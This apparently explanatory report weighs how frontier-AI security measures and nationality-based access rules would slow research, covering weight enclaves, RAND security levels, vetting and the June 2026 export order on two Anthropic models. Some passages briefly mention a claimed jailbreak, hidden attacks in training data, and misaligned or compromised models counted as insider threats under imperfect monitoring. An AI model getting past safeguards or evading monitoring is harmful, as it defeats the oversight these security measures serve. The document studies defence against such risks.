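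Dean assumed that about 1,000 employees of a leading US company worked with model weights in their daily research at the end of 2024. Hardly any of them need to take a copy away, because they can send the model questions, train it further or study its internals on the company's own machines. Weights therefore suit the islands principle of guarding a few sensitive things strictly and leaving the rest alone.

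Methods don't fit it nearly as well. Dean estimated that about 1,000 employees also had broad access to the methods, and many could probably reproduce them from memory. A rival can bribe or hire one of these people. The main defence is compartmentalisation, which scientists resist because they need the secrets for their own work. A researcher who learns that a promising training technique fails at large scale can save colleagues weeks of work by telling them.

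The two thefts also do different damage. A rival that steals weights gets a model that will be out of date once the developer trains a better one, whereas stolen methods can help the rival train its own next model if it has the computers and skill to use them.

### Security levels

Most later proposals for protecting model weights build on a 2024 report by the research institute RAND. The report identified 38 distinct ways to attack weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. RAND also defined five security levels by the kind of attacker a developer should be able to stop.

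| Level | Attacker | Attacker's resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 and several days |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 and several weeks |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled insiders | Up to $1 million, several months and about 10 experts |
| 4 | Foreign intelligence services on ordinary operations | Up to $10 million, a year and about 100 people |
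| 5 | The most capable states on their top-priority operations | Up to $1 billion, several years and about 1,000 people |

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, is trying to turn level 5 into a standard that developers could build to, and has published a first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The task force wants developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

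Senior security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the standard, although Thiergart and colleagues note that contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it. It is voluntary and leaves many questions open, but it is specific enough to show which research steps it would slow.

### Rules around the weights

Under the draft, the weights of the most capable models stay inside "weight enclaves", sealed groups of computers that each occupy a single building. Training, running and fine-tuning these models all happen inside an enclave, as does mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

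The most distinctive measure is a hardware limit on how much data can leave an enclave. It works because model weights are large. Dean expected a frontier model to take up about 8 terabytes by December 2026. If an enclave can send out only 100 kilobytes a second, a thief using all of that bandwidth would need about two and a half years to copy that model.

The limit slows any research that produces a lot of output. If 10,000 AI agents run on the protected model and each writes 200 characters a second, together they produce about 2 megabytes a second, 20 times the limit in this example. Raising the limit enough to let all of this through would cut the time needed to steal the model to 46 days. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave, or sending out only a plan for weaker models to carry out. Researchers who want to read the reasoning,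 for example to look for signs of misbehaviour, would then have to do so inside the enclave.

Training across several data centres would slow down more. Computers that train one model together have to keep exchanging updates, but the draft forbids direct network links between enclaves and requires any data over the limit to travel on encrypted disks. The draft acknowledges that this may make such training infeasible. A developer with computers at several sites might have to train a smaller model or build one much bigger site.

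A limit on outbound data does nothing for methods, because 1 kilobyte gets through in a hundredth of a second.

Requiring approval by two people would slow development less. The draft would require it for sensitive operations on weights or on the encryption keys that protect them, and one of the two must be a specially vetted custodian. This would slow tasks such as copying a saved version of a model to another machine, especially at night, when a failed training run may have to wait for the second person. It should hardly affect someone who only needs answers from the model. A developer can reduce the delays by having enough custodians on duty.

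The restrictions on how researchers access the weights would probably slow research more. Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive coding inside an enclave, so a researcher could not type a command, look at the result and try another. Somebody would have to test every program and sign it cryptographically before it could run there. This would particularly slow interpretability researchers, who often need to see one result before they know what to look for next. It would also slow the debugging of faults that appear only at full scale.

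The rules are looser outside the enclaves, so researchers could try out new code quickly, and AI systems could write and run their own experiments in confined environments without full human review. Early work on small models might therefore continue at close to its normal speed.

The chip requirements could also delay development. The draft calls for accelerators (the specialised chips that train and run models) that can keep data secret even from the computer they are plugged into. Thiergart and colleagues found gaps in current commercial chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell, and chipmakers need years to design new features. A developer that insisted on fully compliant chips might have to wait for them while rivals trained on the fastest chips available.

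### Isolated networks

The enclaves sit within a larger network that has no connection to the internet. This makes it slower to bring in outside material, much as separate classified networks do at the weapons laboratories. Training data, test questions and public software would first go to a separate staging area, where automated tools would check for hidden attacks on the model. People would then review at least a sample of what the tools flag. A researcher who wants to try code published that morning may have to wait.

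This check will delay incoming material, and its benefit is uncertain. Thiergart and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to reliably detect such attacks when the attacker is sophisticated. Isolation still makes it much harder to get secrets out.

The network also contains nothing that the public can reach, so a developer could not sell access to a model directly from it. The developer would have to earn its money from less sensitive models or accept weaker protection once it released a product. The draft is mainly about a company whose best models are worth more for AI research than for serving customers. The ban on public access could be the most costly rule for a company that still depends on customers to pay for its computers.

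Staff could reach the network only from shielded and soundproofed rooms, normally without windows, so nobody could work from home. Wireless devices, including phones, would be forbidden, as would microphones and video calls. Two authorised people would have to be present at all times.

Clearances slow hiring and the movement of people between projects. AI companies can't grant government clearances, so the draft replaces them with five tiers of private vetting. Only people in the top tier may enter the shielded rooms without an escort, but the draft describes that tier as being for custodians of weights. Unless the task force changes this, a developer with 1,000 researchers on the network would have to vet nearly all of them as custodians or provide escorts for them.

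### Separate project teams

None of this stops an authorised researcher from remembering an idea and passing it on. To limit that, a developer has to divide its staff into teams that don't share their results. This makes it harder for researchers to combine findings from different projects. Two teams may also repeat the same failed experiment, and a manager may not know which colleague could solve a problem. Szilard made the same complaint about the Manhattan Project.

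A modest amount of compartmentalisation may achieve surprisingly little. Dean starts from a guess that about 0.5% of key employees are leaking to a rival state, which is roughly the forecast's figure for spies in the Manhattan Project. If each person independently has that chance of being compromised, the chance that a group of *n* people contains at least one leaker is:

1 − 0.995ⁿ

This chance is nearly 100% for 2,000 people, 63% for 200 and 39% for 100. It falls below 10% only when the group shrinks to about 20. At a security forecasting session, Dean asked ten people how likely it was that 200 top researchers on a US government project would include at least one spy or coerced person, even if they were carefully selected. Their average estimate was 51%.

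Small teams limit how much one leaker can give away. If 2,000 researchers work in 20 separate groups of 100, about eight of the groups would contain a leaker on these assumptions, so a rival would learn less than half of the secrets instead of nearly all. But each researcher would also lose access to about 95% of their colleagues' work.

Dean expected a leading US developer to cut the number of people with privileged access to its methods from 2,000 at the end of 2026 to 300 by April 2027 and 100 by the end of that year. In the scenario, the developer can manage with so few because AI systems have taken over most of the research. A developer that still needed its 2,000 scientists would lose far more from such a cut.

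### How large the slowdown might be

Nobody seems to have measured how much any of these security measures slows a frontier developer. Thiergart and colleagues give no estimate, and several published figures that look relevant are judgements about something else.

| Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 78% expected a state to steal frontier weights from a US company before 2030 | A vote by 27 people at an AI security workshop in November 2024 |
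| 56% doubted that a government crash programme with over $100 billion could reach level 5 in under six months | The same 27 people |
| 12 months to get from level 3 to level 5 | Dean's judgement, informed by a poll of ten people |
| 6 months to switch on level 5 | The SL5 Task Force's goal for developers that have prepared in advance |
| 40% slowdown of the leading Chinese developer by December 2027 | Dean's forecast of the effect of US sabotage, which is not a cost of security |

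The votes record the opinions of a small group that chose to attend a workshop on AI security and may worry about theft more than most. The 12-month and 6-month figures are for how long it takes to build the defences. They don't measure how much research time a developer would lose, which could be much shorter or longer.

A simple estimate of the slowdown requires measuring the share *s* of a project's working time that needs direct access to protected weights, and the factor *k* by which the rules multiply the time that work takes. The whole project then takes longer by a fraction *s* × (*k* − 1) of its original length. If an attempt to fix a fault used to take 30 minutes and testing and signing the code adds two hours, *k* is 5.

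| Share of work that needs the weights | Extra time if that work takes twice as long | Extra time if it takes five times as long |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 8% |
| 10% | 10% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 200% |

These illustrative numbers probably overstate the time lost by researchers who can do other work while they wait. They are also based on the assumption that people's time limits a project's progress. If the project is mostly waiting for computers, a slower approval may not delay it as long as the machines stay busy. But a fault that stops the main training run can leave a whole data centre idle.

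Human checks would slow research by a larger factor if AI systems did the work faster than people. If an AI system needs 3 minutes for an attempt that took a person 30, the same two-hour check makes the attempt take 41 times as long, compared with 5 times for the person. The developer would then be under pressure to let AI systems approve the code as well, which is a problem because Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned or compromised model among the insider threats.

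### Would strict security forfeit the lead?

Critics of strict security argue that a developer that adopts it will fall behind competitors that don't. Dean expected US companies to reason this way through 2025, and to gain more from giving staff broad access to weights than from restricting it. One reason was that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its weights, had come close to the frontier, which made stealing a model less attractive because a nearly equal one was free.

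This objection is strong when the lead is short. Suppose level 5 security slowed a year's research by 10%, a loss of 1.2 months, and a theft would wipe out a six-month lead (about the gap Dean assumed between the US and China). The security would then have to cut the chance of a theft by 20 percentage points to make up for the delay. With a two-month lead, it would have to cut the chance by 60 points, which would be possible only if a theft were more likely than not without it.

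But that calculation covers only the race. Stolen weights could also reach criminals or terrorists, and the developer would be unable to restrict or withdraw the model. Those dangers remain even if the theft barely narrows the developer's lead.

Governments could also reduce the competitive disadvantage of adopting strict security. In the November 2024 poll, 63% thought no company would successfully adopt level 5 without both a strong legal incentive and government help. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, proposes a national effort to reach that level. If the government pays for much of the work and every US developer has to do it, none of them loses ground to the others, though all could still lose ground to China.

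The AI Futures Project no longer treats speed as the goal. In July 2026 it called for slower research, with superintelligence delayed until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). For people who want this slowdown, the delay caused by security measures is partly a benefit. But the group also wants AI companies to be more transparent and power to be spread across more companies and countries. Keeping methods strictly secret would work against both aims, but a company could secure its model weights and still tell outsiders how it tests its models.

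A developer also risks taking on much of the burden without getting the protection. If it can't tolerate full isolation, it might adopt an easier version and still call it level 5. The draft would let the company's own security chief certify its facilities, and Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether that gives any meaningful assurance.

### What developers have adopted

Developers have introduced milder versions of several of these measures. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced two-person approval for access to weights and preliminary limits on outbound bandwidth. It said these protections were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, which roughly matches RAND's third level.

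OpenAI has tried compartmentalisation too. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company kept some of its technology on offline computers and blocked outside connections unless somebody approved them. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, staff had to check that colleagues were on the project before discussing it in shared offices. Neither company seems to have published figures on how much research time it has lost to its security measures.

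Such commitments are difficult for outsiders to check. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, defines a "High" security standard. The standard did not specify which attackers it was meant to stop, and AI Lab Watch, a site that assesses AI companies' safety practices, judged it too vague for anyone to tell whether a company was meeting it. Dean's forecast for December 2026 put the leading US developer at level 3 for weights but only level 2 for methods, and no public evidence can confirm or refute that.

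A recent criminal case shows how methods can be vulnerable even if the weights are safe. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in a conference room. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), security footage showed one of the company's engineers near the room about six times that month, although he was not authorized to use the room. OpenAI then installed a camera there, which the FBI says recorded him checking behind the television. Agents arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him.

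The former OpenAI engineer has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations, and his trial is due to start on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). Prosecutors say he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, but they have not charged him with espionage. He was out on bond by 25 November (Combs, 2026, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*).

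OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data. If the charge is true, he didn't need to, because an hour of conversation among executives could easily contain more than a kilobyte of valuable information. No limit on the data centre's outbound traffic would have stopped that information from leaking. The measures that helped were a search of the room, existing security footage and one extra camera. None of them slows research, so a developer can probably do quite a lot to protect its methods before it has to separate its teams.

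### The Department of Energy as a developer

DOE is now trying to develop AI under its own security rules. It leads the Genesis Mission, which aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The executive order that created the mission in November 2025 directed DOE to run its platform in line with classification, supply-chain and federal cybersecurity requirements, and to set the highest standards for vetting users and collaborators. Outside partners who use the mission's data, models or computers must follow strict access rules and comply with export controls.

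These terms apply to a rapidly growing number of people. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that about 15 federal agencies had joined the mission by late November 2026, and that its consortium had grown from about 40 organisations in July to around 70. The first year's awards went to 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). If each project had just ten users, DOE would have almost 3,000 people to vet.

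How much the security measures would slow AI model development depends on how DOE applies its broad instructions. Under its March 2026 order, a foreign scientist may need approval just to log in to the platform from a university office, and approval could take about two months for someone from a sensitive country. DOE already exempts users of its big shared facilities from the risk matrix. Extending that exemption to the platform would make it much easier to use, but the senators who want Chinese nationals out of the laboratories would probably object.

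Faster vetting needs more reviewers, who would compete with research for limited funds. Both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for DOE's AI and quantum office. Wilkinson reported that a draft Senate bill would allow about $468 million for work related to the mission, and Congress had not passed a final budget by late November.

Some of the mission's models may not need secret weights. In August 2026 DOE asked researchers and companies for advice on building open-weight models, which anyone can download (Bennet, 2026, *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models*). Limits on outbound data would protect such a model's weights only until release. DOE could not recall a released model, so it would still have to keep classified data out of the training material and protect that material from tampering. A developer that releases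 its weights can spare its researchers many of the restrictions described above, but it gives up any lead that depends on keeping the weights secret.

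## Foreign researchers and access to frontier AI models

Limits on copying model weights slow everyone who works with the weights, while a rule based on nationality bars some researchers from the work completely without restricting their colleagues. In June 2026 the US government imposed such a rule on a frontier AI developer for 18 days, and it covered the company's staff as well as its customers.

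### The export order of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter. The letter required a licence to release either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign person inside the United States, including foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer but kept its older models available.

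Officials gave several reasons. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), one said that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, or got past its safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to pause the release. The letter cited fears that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it.

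Anthropic thought the danger was minor. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Weaker models found the same vulnerabilities when Anthropic ran the same tests on them, and even its small Haiku 4.5 could write the exploit. If Anthropic was right, the order kept foreigners away from a capability they could get elsewhere. But the company was judging its own product. It also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

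Nobody publicly accused an Anthropic employee of leaking anything. The order applied to the company's staff because it covered foreign persons in general, so it treated a foreign engineer in San Francisco the same as a customer in Moscow. DW, citing the New York Times, reported that it could also shut out Anthropic's employees in allied countries such as Canada and the United Kingdom, which a fear of Chinese and Russian intelligence does not explain.

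This was the first export control to target specific AI models, according to Chow (2026) in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*. The Commerce Department often sends private letters telling chip companies that they need a licence to supply a particular Chinese buyer, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) found no precedent for a letter this broad. Export control experts told Reuters that the regulations do not cover remote access, which is how most people use a model. Commerce backed down before any court had to decide the point.

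On 26 June Commerce let a set of approved US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it dropped the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) quotes the letter that dropped the requirement, which explicitly covered access by foreign staff as well as exports abroad. Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, to work with the government on how it releases future models, and to disclose malicious use. None of the published commitments deals with foreign employees. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls.

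### What the order cost

Neither Anthropic nor anyone else seems to have published an estimate of the research the company lost. Anthropic's account of the episode covers safeguards, customers and relations with the government.

The loss may have been small because foreign staff could still use Claude Opus 4.8 and managers could move work to US colleagues for a couple of weeks. Like the 2004 stand-down at Los Alamos, the interruption was short, so it is weak evidence of the effect of a permanent rule.

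The order may have affected expectations more. *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (The State of AI, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told staff the company had argued forcefully to the government that leadership in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, the commentator Gloster warned that blunt restrictions could "fracture teams" that depend on foreign engineers. These predictions come from people with an interest in open hiring, but the worry is reasonable, because some foreign scientists at Los Alamos turned down jobs in 1999 over restrictions that Congress was only debating.

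On the night of the order, Albergotti (2026) argued in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that the same rule, applied to every developer, would make frontier models unprofitable and perhaps even illegal to develop, because so many foreigners work on them. The effect would depend on how quickly Commerce granted licences. Albergotti would be close to right if each one took months, but the rule would be only a nuisance if Commerce approved most staff within days.

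The suspension may also have made customers abroad less willing to rely on US models. In the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), a group of senators warned in August that sudden cuts in access could push companies and governments towards Chinese models. Part of their evidence was that the share price of a Chinese AI company on a US trade blacklist roughly doubled after the suspension. At most, that rise shows what investors expected, not that any customers switched.

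### Deemed exports and technology control plans

The order built on the older deemed-export rule, under which releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's country of nationality. An engineer who explains a controlled chipmaking process to an Indian colleague in the next office has, in law, exported it to India. Whether the company needs a licence depends on the technology and the country. Exceptions let companies release some technology to nationals of partner countries without a licence, but Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) finds no comparable exception for Chinese nationals.

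AI models complicate the rule because they produce technology on request. Even if Commerce does not control a model, one of the model's answers could contain controlled information, which the developer has then released to whoever asked. The risk is highest inside the company, where staff use unreleased models that are usually more capable and less restricted than the public versions. An evaluator who checks whether a model can help someone build a chemical weapon is deliberately trying to get such an answer. The June order controlled access to the models themselves, so a foreign employee would have needed a licence to use Fable 5 for any task, even correcting spelling.

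Defence contractors, chip companies and universities have handled deemed exports for decades with technology control plans, which are written procedures that set out who may see which technology and on what conditions. The Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

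A contractor's plan typically records who opened which file. Those records are little use when a model generates controlled information on request, so Just Security recommends that AI developers log what staff type into internal models and what the models return. Such logs would deter misuse and help a developer report violations. They would also put much of its research thinking in one place, including methods it could otherwise protect by keeping teams apart, so it would have to guard the logs about as closely as its model weights.

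### Vetting three kinds of staff

Under the Just Security proposal, the depth of a background check depends on how much harm a person's access could do.

| Role | What the person could do | Proposed check |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary staff | Little, since they rarely need controlled information | Immigration status and government lists of restricted people |
| Evaluators of dangerous capabilities, and others who query unreleased models | Obtain controlled information about weapons or cyberattacks from a model | A review of the person's contacts with certain countries |
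| People able to move weights or disable safeguards | Steal a model or make it dangerous | A detailed questionnaire, an assessment adapted from the guidelines for government clearances, and continuous vetting |

The savings depend on how many people fall into each row. At a well-run company, few people should fall into the last one. But the middle row includes everyone who queries an unreleased model, which is probably most of the technical staff at a frontier developer. The SL5 draft has a similar problem with its top tier of vetting.

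The review of contacts comes from a rule on arms exports, under which nationality alone does not bar a person from technical data. The reviewer looks for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, business or financial ties, and other signs that the person might pass the data on. Read literally, the rule would flag a Chinese researcher who phones her parents every week. A developer that applied it that way would exclude nearly everyone from China, even though the review is supposed to assess people individually. To be useful, the review has to distinguish ordinary family contact from ties such as a continuing arrangement with a military institute.

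Some staff will need a licence however well they do in vetting. Each application covers one person and includes a CV, which officials use to assess the risk of diversion. The employee can't do the controlled work until officials decide. Under the stricter arms rules, the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. A developer can't always tell in advance which rules will cover a model's answer, so Just Security accepts that it may have to keep Chinese nationals out of evaluations designed to draw out weapons information. The plan is to judge people individually, but it still excludes some by nationality from a narrow set of tasks.

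### Government help and California law

A private company can check a CV, but it has no access to intelligence files that might show who a candidate's former supervisor really works for. A memorandum that President Trump signed about a week before the June order could help. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" AI companies. The partnerships may include help with vetting staff, as well as threat intelligence and data-centre security.

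The 120 days ran out in early October, and nobody seems to have published an account of what followed or of any developer's staff being vetted this way. The memorandum sets no target for how many people the agencies should check or how fast, and it leaves funding to Congress. Strained relations between the Department of War and Anthropic could also hinder the vetting. The department is now supposed to help companies decide whom to trust, but in February it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

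Government help would also ease a legal problem in California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters. When an employer uses an outside firm's investigative report on a candidate or employee, the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act requires the employer to disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, get written permission and tell the person of the right to request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that counters economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company should not give a counterintelligence assessment to its subject.

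If a federal agency did the check, it could keep the sensitive material and send the company only a recommendation. Just Security also suggests that Congress could override the California requirements for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. Either way, employees would lose the right to a copy, which lets them find mistakes, such as a confusion between two scientists with the same common Chinese name. At DOE, an unresolved concern about a clearance goes to a formal review, and a vetting scheme for AI companies would need a similar process.

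### How much of the workforce is foreign

No frontier developer's workforce figures are public. In April 2026 two Republican senators, Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks, sent identical letters to nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. They asked how many Chinese nationals each company employed and how many had privileged access, according to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026). They also asked each company whether it believed it could robustly secure its weights, according to the text from the Office of Senator Banks (2026). The answers would be more useful than any of the national statistics.

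| Share | Who it describes | Date |
|---|---|---|
| About 70% | Leading AI researchers in the United States who were born or educated abroad | July 2023 |
| 38% | Top AI researchers at US institutions whose first degree is from China | 2022 |
| Over half | People completing science and engineering doctorates in the United States who were foreign nationals | 2015–17 |
| 66% | Promising US AI start-ups with an immigrant founder, out of 50 on a Forbes list | 2019 |

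The first figure comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, and the second from the think tank MacroPolo. Just Security cites both but describes the 38% as a share of researchers publishing at leading conferences in 2024. MacroPolo's tracker appears to cover only top researchers at US institutions, based on papers from the 2022 NeurIPS conference, a major AI meeting. The last two figures are from the Institute for Progress' *Strengthening America’s AI Workforce* (2025).

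These figures all overstate the number of people a nationality rule would remove. A US citizen born in Shanghai counts as foreign-born, but no export rule treats her as a foreign person. Export rules normally treat green card holders like citizens as well. The 70% also includes anyone educated abroad, which could cover an American with a degree from Oxford. Still, if even a third of a developer's best researchers were foreign persons, barring them from its newest model would disrupt a large part of its research.

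### Exclude, vet or recruit

Administration officials considered barring foreign employees of US developers from frontier models before the June executive order on AI, but industry objections kept the idea out of the order, according to The Information, as cited by Just Security. The best-developed argument for excluding people by nationality comes from the senators who want Chinese nationals out of the DOE laboratories. They say that more Chinese nationals come to work there than DOE can vet, as MeriTalk reported, and that a check can miss ties to the Communist Party. Someone with no such ties can also come under pressure later.

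This argument is arguably stronger for an AI developer than for most laboratories, because a researcher can memorize the most valuable methods and the company lacks DOE's counterintelligence staff. A nationality rule is also quick to apply. However, the argument depends on Chinese law and pressure from China, so it supports excluding Chinese nationals and perhaps those of a few similar states, but not an order that shut out Canadians. A rule limited to China would also miss other threats. For example, the engineer accused of bugging an OpenAI conference room, who has pleaded not guilty, is Saudi.

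Whether vetting can replace exclusion depends on how many leakers it would catch. Take a team of 100 that includes 30 Chinese nationals, and suppose for the sake of argument that each of them has a 1% chance of leaking and everyone else 0.3%. The expected number of leakers is:

30 × 0.01 + 70 × 0.003 = 0.51

Replacing the 30 Chinese nationals with people from the lower-risk group reduces the expected number of leakers to 0.30. Vetting the whole team would achieve the same reduction if it stopped 41% of leakers, or 63% if the Chinese nationals' risk were 2%. These probabilities are invented, and nobody knows what share of leakers a good background check would stop. But the calculation shows why supporters of vetting can accept that Chinese nationals carry a higher risk and still oppose a ban. Vetting also covers the other 70 people, who account for two fifths of the expected leakers in the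 first example. A developer could do both, but it would lose 30 researchers.

The third position is that the United States should both bring in more foreign researchers and protect its secrets more tightly. The Institute for Progress wants the Pentagon to identify and recruit top AI researchers, possibly including people at Chinese AI companies. Its model is Project Paperclip, which brought German rocket scientists to the United States after the Second World War. The institute also wants the government to reissue over 300,000 unused green cards, let foreign staff renew visas without leaving the country, and publish clear guidance on deemed exports. In one survey, now several years old, a third of the AI PhDs who had left the United States called immigration constraints highly relevant to their decision.

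Recruiting a researcher from a rival country strengthens the recruiting country and deprives the rival of that person's work. China also recruits abroad through programmes such as Qiming, which has approached top researchers with no ties to China, so some of the people the United States turns away have another offer.

The risk is that some recruits will be spies. If each new researcher has the same small chance of leaking, hiring twice as many doubles the expected number of leakers. But if the number of spies is limited by how many agents a foreign service can run, hiring more people may add few or none. The actual increase is probably somewhere in between, and it matters less if new arrivals start on work away from the model weights and the best methods. Their work would still free other researchers for the sensitive projects.

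A review of contacts would flag the people the government plans to recruit, because a researcher hired from a Chinese AI company has recently had a Chinese employer and probably has family in China. These recruits might also need licences, with no exception to speed up the process. More recruitment would therefore achieve little without faster vetting and some willingness to approve people whose files raise concerns.

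### When models do more of the research

All three positions assume that human researchers are valuable enough to compete for. They may become less valuable as AI models take over more of the work, as happens in the *AI 2027* scenario.

Top researchers are so valuable in large part because they choose experiments well. A developer with many more ideas than it has the computing power to test gains little from another average researcher, but a lot from a person or model that picks the right experiments. If models learn to do this better than most people, losing a typical researcher will hurt a developer much less than it used to.

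People may stay valuable for longer in other parts of the job, such as deciding which problems to work on and whether to commit a data centre to one training run for months. Mistakes here are expensive and slow to show up, so a company may be reluctant to leave these decisions to a model.

The effect of losing researchers also depends on whether models can work independently of people. Suppose a developer loses 30% of its researchers. If people do all the research, it slows by 30%. If models do half of it on their own, it slows by 15%, and if they do nine tenths, by only 3%. But if a person has to check every result before the next experiment starts, and the checkers are already busy, losing 30% of them could still slow all the research by 30%. Developers have good reason to keep such checks while methods for monitoring models remain imperfect.

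Automation, by contrast, increases the output lost under a rule like the June order, which left foreign researchers in their jobs but took away their access to the newest models. Suppose a researcher gets five times as much done with the best model as with none. If she is barred from all models, she loses 80% of her output. If she can fall back on an older model that makes her four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff could fall back on Opus 4.8, she loses 20%. As models do more of the work, employing someone who is barred from using them becomes less useful.

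A developer that needs fewer people can also vet each of them thoroughly. Deep checks are much more practical for 100 researchers than for 2,000, and a wait of several months for a licence matters less if it affects five people. However, each remaining researcher would know more, so a mistake in vetting one of them would be more damaging.

Researchers pushed out of US companies may also be more valuable to a Chinese developer than to the company they left. A company with less capable models has to rely more on people to choose its experiments, and much of what it lacks may be the methods these researchers remember. US developers could have little need for these researchers well before their rivals stop wanting them.
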